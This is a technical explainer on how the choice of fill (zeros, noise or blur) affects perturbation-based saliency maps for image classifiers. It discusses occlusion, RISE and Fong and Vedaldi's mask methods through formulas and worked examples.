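# Blur, noise and zero fill in perturbation-based saliency maps

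## How perturbation-based saliency works and what a substrate is

A saliency map is a heat map that scores each pixel or region of an input, usually an image, by how much it contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. People use saliency maps to check whether a model relies on sensible features. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) gives the example of a model that classifies a biopsy image as malignant. A good map would help a pathologist tell whether the classification came from the shape of the cells or from a smudge on the slide.

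Perturbation-based saliency replaces part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Unlike methods that compute the map from the model's gradients or internal activations, it requires no access to the model's internals, so it works for any architecture. A reader can also trace each value in the map back to particular edits of the image. The drawback is computing time, since every edit requires another run.

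Most models accept only complete inputs, so a method that hides part of an image has to replace the hidden pixels with something. Cooper and colleagues call this replacement content the substrate; other papers call it the baseline, the reference or the fill. The usual choices are zeros, random noise and a blurred copy of the same image. The choice can determine whether a region that the output depends on completely gets a high score or a score of zero.

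### The procedure

The occlusion method of Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, is the easiest version to follow. In outline:

1. Run the model on the intact image and note its score for the class of interest, for instance the probability of "dog".
2. Choose a region, such as a small square in the top left corner.
3. Replace the pixels in that region with the substrate and leave the rest alone.
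4. Run the model on the altered image and record how far the score drops.
5. Move the square a few pixels along and repeat until it has covered the whole image.
6. Write each drop at the place where the square stood, and average the values where squares overlap.

A 32-pixel square moved in steps of 8 pixels across a 224-by-224-pixel image has 25 positions across and 25 down, so one map takes 625 runs plus one on the intact image. Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square and plotted the remaining probability at each position, which carries the same information as the drop. One of their photographs shows a Pomeranian and a ball. When the square covers the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" falls sharply, and if the ball is still visible, the most probable label becomes "tennis ball".

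Later methods all have to put something in the regions they hide, and differ mainly in which regions they choose and how they combine the results. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), cuts the image into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), hides random subsets of them and fits a small linear model to the scores, whose weights form the map. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dim random combinations of regions and average the results. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use gradient descent to find the smallest edit that destroys the score. Cooper and colleagues' method, HiPe, starts with large regions and subdivides only those that matter.

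In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) present a common framework for 26 explanation methods that simulate removing features, many of them from outside computer vision. They describe each method by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the measurements into an explanation. These choices are largely independent, so one could run RISE with a blurred substrate or occlusion with a noisy one.

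*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a longer companion paper, traces the underlying logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that agree in every circumstance but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance. Hiding an image patch fits this method imperfectly because it both removes the old content and adds new content, so the drop in score mixes the two effects.

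### The blending formula

For each pixel, the altered image is a mixture of the original and the substrate:

$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\,a$$

Here $x$ is the original value, $a$ is the substrate's value at the same place, and $m$ is the mask, an array of numbers from 0 to 1. Where $m$ is 1 the original pixel stays, where it is 0 the substrate takes over completely, and values in between give a partial fade. (Some papers reverse the convention. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, let 1 mark the pixels to replace.)

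The three common substrates differ only in $a$. A zero substrate sets $a = 0$ everywhere. A noisy substrate draws each value of $a$ at random, usually from a uniform or Gaussian distribution. A blurred substrate takes $a$ from a copy of the image smoothed by a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights fall off with distance along a bell curve whose standard deviation, in pixels, is the blur width $\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ removes coarser detail. In Fong and Vedaldi's version of blur, the mask sets the blur width at each pixel instead of blending two images, but the result is the same when every pixel is either fully kept or fully blurred.

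Subtracting the altered image from the original gives

$$x - x' = (1-m)(x - a)$$

This is the entire change to the model's input, and the original content enters it only through $x - a$. A perturbation map therefore measures the model's response to the difference between the content and the substrate, not to the content alone. If a region already matches its replacement, the altered image is identical to the original and the drop is exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on that region.

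In raw pixel values, 0 is black. But most image classifiers standardise their inputs by subtracting the average of the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, after which 0 stands for the dataset's mean colour. For ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which many classifiers train, Tokas and colleagues give this colour as (124, 116, 104) on the usual 0-to-255 scale for red, green and blue, which is a slightly warm grey. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that in RISE, multiplying the mask into an already preprocessed input amounts to choosing this mean-colour fill. Two implementations of the same method can therefore fill with black or with grey, depending on where in the code the multiplication happens.

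### What a substrate has to do

A good substrate would remove the information in the region without adding anything the model reacts to. If residual information remains, the model can still use it, and the map understates the region's importance. If the substrate adds something the model reacts to, part of the change in output is a perturbation artifact, which comes from the look of the replacement and would have occurred even if the original content had been irrelevant. A broader worry is that a photograph with a black square in it is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on such inputs may be unreliable in ways that nobody can trace to a particular edge or colour.

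Petsiuk and colleagues describe both failures. If an oval part of an image is pasted onto a flat canvas, the classifier may well label it a balloon. Blurring a tiny region often has little effect, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings and the coarse information left after blurring. They used a blurred substrate for one of their tests and a constant one for another.

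Covert and colleagues define feature removal precisely. Let $S$ be the set of features that a method keeps. They require a function $F(x, S)$ that depends only on the kept features, so that $F(x, S) = F(y, S)$ whenever two inputs $x$ and $y$ agree on $S$. Zero fill meets this requirement because it computes $f(x_S, 0)$, which doesn't use the hidden values. Blur violates it because the filter computes the replacement from the pixels it is meant to remove. Covert and colleagues conclude that blurring does not fully remove features, and they give mountains as an example of large, low-frequency objects that survive it. Noise is an intermediate case that they don't discuss in quite this form. The random values don't depend on the hidden pixels, so the average over many draws meets the requirement, but a single draw gives only a rough estimate of that average.

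A substrate can pass this test without being neutral. A black square passes perfectly but may still introduce four sharp edges. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues argue for a more demanding ideal, which is to average the model's output over everything that could plausibly fill the region, given the rest of the image. Of the available approaches, they argue, only this one is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In principle it meets both demands, but it is hard to compute for images, which is a large part of why substitutes that need less computation are still used. Fong and Vedaldi say they wanted to imitate natural imaging effects but had no access to the process that generates images, so they settled on constants, noise and blur as "obvious proxies".

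### An example with four pixels

Suppose a model's score is the mean of the four pixels in a region, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). All four have the value 0.8 and lie in a wide area of the same shade. The score is then 0.8, and it comes entirely from these pixels.

Zero fill brings the score to 0, a drop of 0.8. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5, so the score falls to 0.5 on average, a drop of 0.3. A single draw can differ considerably from that average, because the mean of four uniform random numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.14. With blur, every neighbour is also 0.8, so the weighted average is 0.8, the image doesn't change and the drop is 0.

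Suppose the model instead detects darkness, with a score of 1 minus the mean, and the four pixels and their surroundings are black. The score is 1. Zero fill and blur both replace black with black, so both give a drop of 0. Noise lowers the score to 0.5 on average, a drop of 0.5. Noise is the only substrate that produces a drop here, although its drop in the bright region was less than half of zero fill's. If the zeros were inserted after standardisation, with a dataset mean of 0.5, zero fill would produce mid-grey and give drops of 0.3 in the bright case and 0.5 in the dark one, the same as the average for noise.

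Blur does better when the model responds to texture, because blurring removes fine detail. Suppose the four pixels have weights +1/4, −1/4, +1/4 and −1/4, so that the score rises with stripes and ignores overall brightness. If the pixels are 1, 0, 1, 0 in a wide striped area, the score is 0.5. A filter much wider than the stripes turns every pixel into roughly 0.5, so the positive and negative weights cancel and the score drops by 0.5. Zero fill gives the same drop, and so does noise on average.

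The general rule for a linear model, with weights $w$, is that replacing a region lowers the score by the sum of $w(x - a)$ over its pixels. With $a = 0$ this becomes the sum of $w\,x$. Fong and Vedaldi reach the same product from another direction: the plain gradient of a linear model is just $w$, identical for every image and so useless as a map of any particular one, whereas the derivative with respect to a multiplying mask is $w$ times $x$. The rule also shows where each substrate must give zero:

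- Zero fill gives zero for any content that already has the value 0.
- Noise gives zero, on average, for content at the mean level of the noise. Four mid-grey pixels under the brightness model are an example: zero fill gives 0.5 there and noise gives 0.
- Blur gives zero for any content that is smooth over distances larger than the filter, whether bright, dark or grey.

In each of these cases, the model may still use the region despite its low value. Each substrate misses different content, so a map made with only one of them can't distinguish an irrelevant region from one that resembles its replacement.

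Blur's result in the first case can be defended. In a wide uniform area the surroundings already predict the four pixels, so Covert and colleagues' average over plausible contents would also give a drop near 0. "Importance" can mean either what the score depends on or what a region contributes beyond what its surroundings imply, and the defence uses the second meaning. It fails when the surroundings don't predict the region. Suppose the four pixels are in the middle of a pale disc on a dark background, the disc is much wider than the filter, and the region under test is the whole disc. The dark surroundings don't imply a pale disc, and a plausible fill would often be dark, yet the blurred copy leaves the middle of the disc as pale as before.

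The example probably understates artifacts. Its models use only the pixels inside the region, so the border between the fill and the rest of the image doesn't affect the score. A deep network has filters that span that border, and its response to noise may not average out as neatly as a linear model's.

### Which methods use which substrate

Cooper and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "Blurred, noisy or zero substrates are the most commonly used", and most of the better-known methods fit this description. The table adds three new methods. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues (2014) varied the occlusion method by using a patch of random pixel values. Covert and colleagues class Extremal Perturbation, a 2019 successor to Fong and Vedaldi's method, as Gaussian blur too. Greydanus and colleagues (2018)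 made saliency maps for agents that play Atari video games.

| Method | Authors | Substrate |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeiler and Fergus | Grey square |
| Occlusion with noise | Zhou and colleagues | Random pixel values |
| LIME, for images | Ribeiro and colleagues | Grey superpixels |
| RISE | Petsiuk and colleagues | Zero, through multiplication by the mask |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Fong and Vedaldi | Blur, with $\sigma$ up to 10 pixels; constant colour and noise as alternatives |
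| Extremal Perturbation | Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi | Blur |
| Atari maps | Greydanus and colleagues | Blurred copy of the game frame |
| HiPe | Cooper and colleagues | Mean colour of the region itself |

Covert and colleagues classify occlusion as a zero-fill method, while Zeiler and Fergus described a grey square. These may well be the same thing, because Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the mean of the training images from every input, so a zero corresponds to an average, greyish colour in the photograph. HiPe's local mean falls outside the three usual categories, although it would give the same drops as blur in the four-pixel cases.

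All three substrates are still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs RISE on two industrial datasets, multiplying each image by 4,000 random masks, and uses the result as a black-box control for methods that read a network's internals. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues track which objects game-playing agents rely on as training proceeds. Their main tool propagates relevance backwards through the network, but they repeat key results with Greydanus and colleagues' perturbation method.

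The method of Tokas and colleagues scores whole concepts, such as a smile or a necktie, by hiding the patches where the concept appears. It has seven fills, including black, Gaussian noise and a blur with $\sigma$ of 20 pixels, and for each image it picks the one that best removes the concept according to a separate vision-language model. The noise is centred on 0 on the 0-to-255 scale and the code clips negative values, so about half the values become 0 and the patch is closer to a speckled zero fill than to the mid-level noise of the four-pixel example. Tokas and colleagues test their method against "ground truth" scores that come from hiding annotated regions with zero fill alone, so those scores carry that substrate's bias. They acknowledge that the way these scores are produced resembles their method, and they ran a further experiment to address this.

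## Fong and Vedaldi's comparison of constant, noise and blur (2017)

In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi defined three fills for the hidden region of an image, a constant, noise and blur, and chose blur for most of their maps. Their method learns the region's shape by gradient descent instead of sliding a fixed square over the image. A learned shape can destroy a classifier's score by forming a strange pattern with the fill while the object stays visible. Their main argument for blur was that it gives the mask less material for such patterns. This argument concerns what a fill adds to an image, and their experiments show little about whether blur removes the original evidence.

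### The operators

The constant and noisy substrates follow the blending formula. For the constant, $a$ is an average colour $\mu_0$, which is close to a zero substrate if the input is standardised. For noise, $a$ is a separate Gaussian random value $\eta(u)$ at each pixel $u$. For blur, the mask sets the width of the filter. With $x_0$ for the original image and $\Phi(x_0; m)$ for the altered one:

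$$\Phi(x_0; m)(u) = \int g_{\sigma_0(1-m(u))}(v-u)\,x_0(v)\,dv \quad \text{(blur)}$$

The function $g$ gives the weights of the Gaussian filter, and $\sigma_0$ is the largest blur width, which Fong and Vedaldi set to 10 pixels. Where $m$ is 1, the width is 0 and the pixel is unchanged. The width is 5 pixels where $m$ is 0.5 and 10 pixels where $m$ is 0.

The 2017 paper gives the width as $\sigma_0 m(u)$, which is almost certainly a slip. Taken literally, this would blur most heavily where the other two operators keep the image. It would also break the method, because the objective penalizes every pixel where $m$ is below 1, so blurring the whole image would incur no penalty and leaving it unchanged would incur the maximum. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, write the width with $1-m(u)$ instead.

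Changing the filter's width and blending in a blurred copy give different results when the mask is only partly on. For smooth stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, blending with a heavily blurred copy at $m = 0.5$ leaves about half of their contrast, whereas a filter with a width of 5 pixels leaves less than 1%. *explain.py*, a third-party version of the method on GitHub, blends in a single blurred copy instead of varying the width. It makes this copy with a median filter, which replaces each pixel by the median of the 11-by-11 square around it. A median filter keeps the outlines of large objects fairly sharp, so it probably removes less than a wide Gaussian does. The script also saves a picture of the altered image, but it makes that picture with a different blurred copy from the one used in the network's input.

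### The deletion and preservation games

Fong and Vedaldi set up the search for a mask as a game with two versions. In the deletion game, the aim is to hide as little of the image as possible while making the score $f_c$ of class $c$ collapse:

$$\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

The first term adds up how much of the image the mask hides, and $\lambda$ sets the price. In the preservation game, the aim is to keep as little as possible while the score stays high:

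$$\min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

The deletion and preservation games can give different answers. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the label "dog", the deletion game has to hide both, while the preservation game can keep just one. Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”* that deletion gave the better-looking maps. Their explanation is that an image always contains some evidence to delete, while a score that starts out low is hard to raise without introducing artifacts.

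The deletion objective that they actually ran has more terms:

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot - \tau), m))\right]$$

- The $\lambda_1$ term is the price of hidden area, with a default weight of 0.0001. If the sum runs over the 784 cells of the mask described below, hiding the entire image costs about 0.08. The class score is a probability between 0 and 1, so it dominates, and hiding one more cell pays off whenever that lowers the probability by more than 0.0001.
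- The $\lambda_2$ term, called total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. The default weight is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 3, which makes abrupt steps expensive. Before weighting, a single jump from 0 to 1 costs 1, while ten steps of 0.1 cost 0.01 in total.
- The last term averages the score over small random shifts $\tau$ of the image relative to the mask, of up to 3 pixels in the default setting. A mask that covers an object still covers it after such a shift. A pattern that works only when it lines up with particular edges stops working.

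The mask's low resolution also prevents it from containing detail only a few pixels across. The optimiser adjusts a 28-by-28 grid, which the method enlarges by a factor of 8 to the image's size of 224 by 224 pixels and smooths with a Gaussian filter 5 pixels wide.

The classifier was GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network from 2014, and each mask took 300 steps of the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.1. Every step uses the network's gradient, whereas occlusion and RISE need only the model's outputs. Fong and Vedaldi tried random and uniform starting masks, but a disc in the centre of the image worked best. They used the smallest disc that lowered the score by 99%, measured against the score of the fully blurred image, and if no disc did so they started with everything hidden.

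In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, a learned mask revealed that a network relied more on a spoon than on a jar of sauce to label a photograph "chocolate sauce". The network gave this label a probability of 0.610. Blurring a box around the sauce-filled jar lowered the probability to 0.351, but blurring a box around the spoon lowered it to 0.015. Fong and Vedaldi suspect that training photographs with this label contain more spoons than jars, and those they looked through seemed to confirm it.

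### Masks that draw instead of deleting

Two failures motivated most of these restrictions. GoogLeNet recognised a cup of espresso in one image with a probability of 0.9964. Fong and Vedaldi trained a mask on this image with the constant, noisy and blurred substrates applied jointly. The mask reduced the probability to 0.0000, but it did so by adding highly structured swirls along the rim of the cup. In the other image, the network recognised a maypole with a probability of 0.9568. A mask trained with the constant substrate alone also reduced this probability to 0.0000, but it put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole. A user who read this mask as a saliency map would conclude that the network recognises maypoles by patches of sky.

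Such solutions are unsurprising because the optimiser's objective rewards a low score and a small hidden area but doesn't require the object to disappear. Researchers already knew from adversarial examples that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. A network learns from natural images, and training puts little constraint on its output for anything else. Gradient descent searches directly for changes that lower the score, so it will find these weak points if the mask is flexible enough. A full-resolution mask has 50,176 separate values. Suppose the score were linear and fading one pixel by 1% lowered it by only 0.0001. Fading half of the pixels by 1% would then lower the score by about 2.5, and a person would probably see no difference.

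The replacement used for masked pixels limits which patterns the mask can add to the image. The change to the image is $(1-m)(x_0-a)$, where $a$ is the replacement value. In a clear sky $x_0$ is nearly uniform, so with a constant fill $x_0-a$ is nearly uniform too. The mask's shape therefore appears in the sky in a contrasting colour, with edges as sharp as the mask's own. A noisy fill also adds speckle within that shape, which creates contrasts between neighbouring pixels. Blur leaves clear sky almost unchanged, whatever shape the mask takes. To lower the score with blur, the mask has to cover parts of the image that have detail, which in the maypole photograph is mostly the pole.

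Blur also can't make a pixel darker than the darkest pixel within the filter's reach or brighter than the brightest, because each blurred pixel is a weighted average of its surroundings. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) make this argument more formally in *Attribution in Scale and Space*. Their method uses progressively blurred images, and they claim that its perturbations are free of artifacts because it satisfies the axioms of scale-space theory, which roughly require that blurring never creates structure absent from the sharper image.

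That guarantee applies when the whole image has the same blur width, but not when a mask changes the width from pixel to pixel. For example, if brightness along a strip of the image follows $x(u) = u^2$, a Gaussian filter of width $\sigma$ turns it into $u^2 + \sigma^2$, so a mask that varies $\sigma$ adds a brightness pattern that follows its own shape. The effect disappears in flat areas and along even gradients, but near a strong edge, such as the rim of a cup, blur also lets the mask create structure. The espresso experiment can't show how much this matters in practice, because all three substrates were active and any of them could have contributed to the swirls.

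### How far the argument for blur goes

The claim that blur is less prone to artifacts is plausible, mostly because of the stencil mechanism, but the direct evidence is thin. Fong and Vedaldi show one failure with a constant fill and one with all three fills together, but none with noise alone, and they don't count how often each fill goes wrong. The maypole run used the same penalty weights as their standard blurred maps, which suggests that those penalties aren't enough when the fill is constant. But in that run they minimised the scores of the five most probable classes instead of one, and they don't list the jitter or the mask resolution, so the fill may not be the only difference. The espresso mask was less constrained because both of its penalty weights were a tenth of the standard ones.

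One of Fong and Vedaldi's tests, the pointing game, comes closer to comparing blur with a constant fill while holding the shapes fixed. A saliency method scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies on an object of the right class. On 20,721 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, occlusion with blur scored 45.4% and occlusion with a constant fill scored 44.5%. This small gain may not be due entirely to blur, because the constant version used 35-pixel squares with hard edges, while the blurred version used 35-pixel circles with softened edges. Fong and Vedaldi had predicted that blur would do better partly because of the softer edges, but a constant fill could be given soft edges too.

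None of this shows whether blur removes the evidence. Blur has a more serious problem, which comes from the same property as its advantage. It barely changes smooth regions, so it can't add patterns to a clear sky, but it can't remove the sky either. The mask therefore gains nothing by covering the sky, even if the network relies on it.

Fong and Vedaldi's measure of suppression leaves out any evidence that survives blurring, because they scaled scores so that the fully blurred image counts as complete suppression. If a network gives the target class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.3 on the fully blurred one, a mask that lowers the probability to 0.306 counts as 99% suppression, even though about a third of the original probability remains.

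Another of their experiments is better evidence that blur finds regions that matter. They turned the learned masks into simple on-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images, filling the masked regions with a constant, noise and blur in turn. Scores fell quickly with all three, including the constant, which keeps none of the original content. So the masked regions were probably important whether or not they were blurred. But the experiment tested only regions that a mask had already selected. If a mask left out some evidence because blur failed to remove it, this experiment would not detect the omission.

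Their comparison of animal parts shows how the omission could affect a conclusion. On average, the learned masks marked eyes as more important than feet in every one of 76 animal classes. GoogLeNet may well rely more on eyes, but the choice of blur could also contribute to this result, because blur removes small, high-contrast features such as eyes more thoroughly than a large paw of even colour. Repeating the measurement with a constant fill would help to separate the network's reliance on eyes from the effect of the blur.

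### Extremal Perturbation (2019)

Two years later, Fong and colleagues kept the blur and replaced the penalties on the mask. Their complaint about the earlier objective was that it adds up a class score, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to say which mask is right. The new method, Extremal Perturbation, fixes the area in advance and looks for the best mask of that size:

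$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \lVert m \rVert_1 = a|\Omega|}{\arg\max} \; f_c(m \otimes x)$$

Here $a$ is the fraction of the image to keep, $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of sufficiently smooth masks, and $m \otimes x$ is the image with everything outside the mask blurred. This is the preservation game with the mask's area fixed. The method solves it for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% and reports the smallest area at which the score reaches that of the intact image.

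To enforce the area, the method sorts all mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a target list. For a mask of ten cells and an area of 20%, the target is eight zeros followed by two ones. The objective penalises the squared difference from this list with a weight so large that the mask has to match it almost exactly. To make the mask smooth, the method spreads each cell of a coarse grid into a soft-edged disc and gives each pixel approximately the highest value among the discs that reach it. Ordinary smoothing would average the values instead and reduce a small region of ones to values well below 1.

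The new masks look more stable. In *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”* (2019), Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi compare them with the 2017 masks on 60 ImageNet images. The older masks always form a single connected region and sometimes miss the object completely, while the new ones can pick out several separate objects. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi suggest that the competing penalties are probably part of the reason for the instability. They computed the new masks on the VGG16 network and the old ones on GoogLeNet, so some of the difference may come from the networks. Both methods use blur, so the comparison does not test the substrate.

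Residual information has a different effect in the preservation game, where the network receives the kept region together with a blurred version of everything else and can use both. In one example, keeping about 15% of a photograph of a porcupine gave a higher score than the intact image. If the blurred remainder still suggests a brown animal on the ground, the kept 15% didn't produce that score alone, and a substrate that removed more information might have required a larger region. The published figures show the hidden area in black for clarity, although the network received a blurred one, so this effect is easy to overlook.

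Fong and colleagues mention fading to black as an alternative to blurring, and Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* offers both options, but they didn't compare the two in their 2019 experiments. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal (2020) instead filled the hidden region with generated content, and reported a variant of the 2017 method that was substantially more accurate and had four fewer settings to tune.

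## Zero fill in occlusion maps and RISE

Zero fill removes all of a region's original content, including large areas of even colour that a Gaussian blur leaves almost unchanged, but it puts a flat patch in the image the network receives. The colour of that patch depends on preprocessing. Zero is black in raw RGB values, but it is the mean colour if the dataset mean has been subtracted from the image.

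### Which colour zero stands for

To standardise an image, the preprocessing step computes for each colour channel

$$z = \frac{v-\mu}{s}$$

where $v$ is the pixel's value on a scale from 0 to 1, $\mu$ is the channel's mean and $s$ is its standard deviation. The usual ImageNet values for red, green and blue are $\mu = (0.485, 0.456, 0.406)$ and $s = (0.229, 0.224, 0.225)$. Setting $z$ to 0 gives $v = \mu$, and multiplying by 255 gives the warm grey of ImageNet's mean colour. Setting $v$ to 0 gives black, and the network then receives $z = (-2.12, -2.04, -1.80)$. A black patch is therefore about two standard deviations darker than the average pixel. Some models use 0.5 as the mean of every channel, which makes zero a neutral mid-grey.

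Two papers that both report a zero fill may therefore have used different fill colours. Petsiuk and colleagues describe RISE as reducing pixel intensities to zero, which sounds like black, but it fills them with the mean colour. The deletion test in the RISE paper has the same ambiguity. Its pseudocode sets pixels to 0, while the text describes a constant grey, and the two agree only if the image is already standardised. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) used black for most of its experiments and tested the mean colour as an alternative.

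In RISE software, the colour of a zero fill also depends on whether the image is preprocessed before masking. Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* multiplies its input by the masks, so the fill is grey for a standardised image and black for a raw one. DIANNA's *7 rise imagenet*, a tutorial for an explanation library, preprocesses the photograph before running RISE, so its fill is grey. The RISE module in MindSpore, a deep-learning framework, sets hidden pixels to a constant, 0 by default, and the colour again depends on what the user passes in. For others to reproduce its images, a paper would have to give the fill as a colour or say whether masking came before or after preprocessing.

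### How RISE builds a map

RISE hides about half of the image at a time, in random patterns, and works out from thousands of runs which pixels tend to be visible when the score is high. With Petsiuk and colleagues' settings, the procedure is:

1. Draw a 7-by-7 grid in which each cell is 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells so that the mask fades gradually between 1 and 0.
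3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, which shifts the grid by up to 32 pixels in each direction.
4. Multiply the preprocessed image by this mask and record the model's score for the class of interest.
5. Repeat with 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network or 8,000 for ResNet-50, and average the masks, weighting each one by the score it produced.

For a pixel $\lambda$, the value in the map is

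$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where $N$ is the number of masks, $M_i$ is the $i$-th mask, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value, here 0.5. If the masks were strictly on or off, this would be the model's average score over the runs that left the pixel visible, as Covert and colleagues note.

An irrelevant pixel therefore doesn't get a value of zero. Suppose an image has two cells, A and B, and the model's score is 0.9 when A is visible and 0.1 when it isn't. Over the four possible masks, A gets a value of 0.9. B gets 0.5, the average score over all masks, because its visibility makes no difference. Hiding A lowers the score by 0.8 on average, twice the difference between A's value and the overall average. With on-off masks, this relation holds for every pixel when the probability of being visible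 is 0.5, so a RISE map ranks pixels in the same order as their average drops.

RISE uses a coarse grid partly because masking each pixel independently could produce adversarial patterns. Independent masking would also allow $2^{50176}$ different masks, compared with $2^{49}$ for the grid before shifting, and a larger set needs more samples for a good estimate. Petsiuk and colleagues chose bilinear enlargement partly because it avoids sharp edges in the masked image.

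The formula contains no fill term, but the multiplication supplies one. If $m$ is the mask value at a pixel, the network receives $mz$. Undoing the standardisation shows which colour this corresponds to:

$$\mu + s\,(mz) = m\,v + (1-m)\,\mu$$

This is the blending formula with the mean colour $\mu$ as the substrate. The standard deviation cancels out. Multiplying the raw image by the mask instead gives $mv$, which fades to black.

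RISE uses a constant fill, but its masks are random, so its maps can vary between runs. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George ran it three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 32,768 masks per run, and counted a map as converged if the three results were close enough to each other. Only 389 images converged. This figure probably makes RISE look worse than it is, because they took the threshold from the peak of the distribution of distances, so many images were bound to exceed it. One goldfish photograph did not converge with half of the mask cells visible but did with a tenth visible.

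The number of masks required depends heavily on the grid. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) reports that about 300 usually suffice for a coarse grid, while a fine one can need tens of thousands. It also notes that masks that hide everything or nothing carry no information. Such masks almost never occur with the standard 7-by-7 grid, but with a 3-by-3 grid and a tenth of the cells visible on average, more than a third of the masks hide the entire image.

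### Content that matches the fill

In the two-cell example, suppose that cell A contains the decisive evidence but is exactly the colour of the fill. All four masks then give a score of 0.9, so both cells get 0.9 in the map, even though only cell A influences the output.

A photograph in the RISE paper shows why the choice between black and grey fill could matter. It contains several sheep, but ResNet-50 also detects a cow. The RISE map for "cow" marks the black sheep, which suggests that the cow prediction came from that animal. Suppose the black fleece has a green value of 20 out of 255 and the white fleece has 230. Fading to the mean of 116 changes them by similar amounts, 96 and 114. Fading to black changes them by 20 and 230, so the map would probably understate the role of the black sheep. Grey fill has the same problem with grey objects such as asphalt, concrete and elephants.

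The size of the hidden region also matters. A black square inside a black cat doesn't change the image, but a square that covers the whole cat on a snowy lawn also erases its outline, and the score may fall sharply. A map made with small squares could therefore mark the cat's edge as important and its body as irrelevant, even if the network uses both. RISE's cells are about 32 pixels wide, so a few fill-coloured pixels in a cell with other content share that cell's score. The risk of missing important fill-coloured pixels becomes serious when they cover an area larger than a cell.

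*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls zero "often pathological" as a default reference point for images, because black pixels are themselves features and the resulting values do not separate a pixel's importance to the model from whether it is nonzero. This criticism concerns path methods, which add up gradients along a route from a reference image to the real one, but the same problem arises in occlusion.

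One of Sarpong and Commey's examples also applies here. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1. If the fill is $(0, 0)$, hiding either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both look essential. If the fill is $(1, 0)$, hiding the first input has no effect, although the output still depends on it. Sarpong and Commey consider such results valid relative to their reference points. One of the axioms behind SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, even requires a feature equal to its reference to get a value of zero. This is mathematically consistent, but a person looking at a heat map will read the zero as meaning that the model doesn't use the feature.

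The usual deletion test won't reveal the omission. It removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, from most to least important, and gives the map a better score if the model's confidence falls quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with a constant grey, so deleting a region that is already grey has no effect on confidence, even if the network relies on it, and a map scores better by ranking that region last. With ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on this test, against 0.142 for occlusion with a sliding square, where lower is better. RISE may well be more accurate overall, but the comparison can't show what both methods missed. A second map made with a clearly different fill, such as white, would catch many of these cases, because a region can't match both colours, but it would take twice the computation.

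### Patches that resemble something

The second weakness is that a flat patch is itself a visible shape. Jain and colleagues called the resulting distortion missingness bias. The model responds to the pattern of blanked regions instead of predicting from what remains. In one of their examples, ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of a flatworm. With patches blacked out, it classified the same photograph as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were removed. A photograph covered in black squares looks somewhat like a crossword, which is one of ImageNet's classes.

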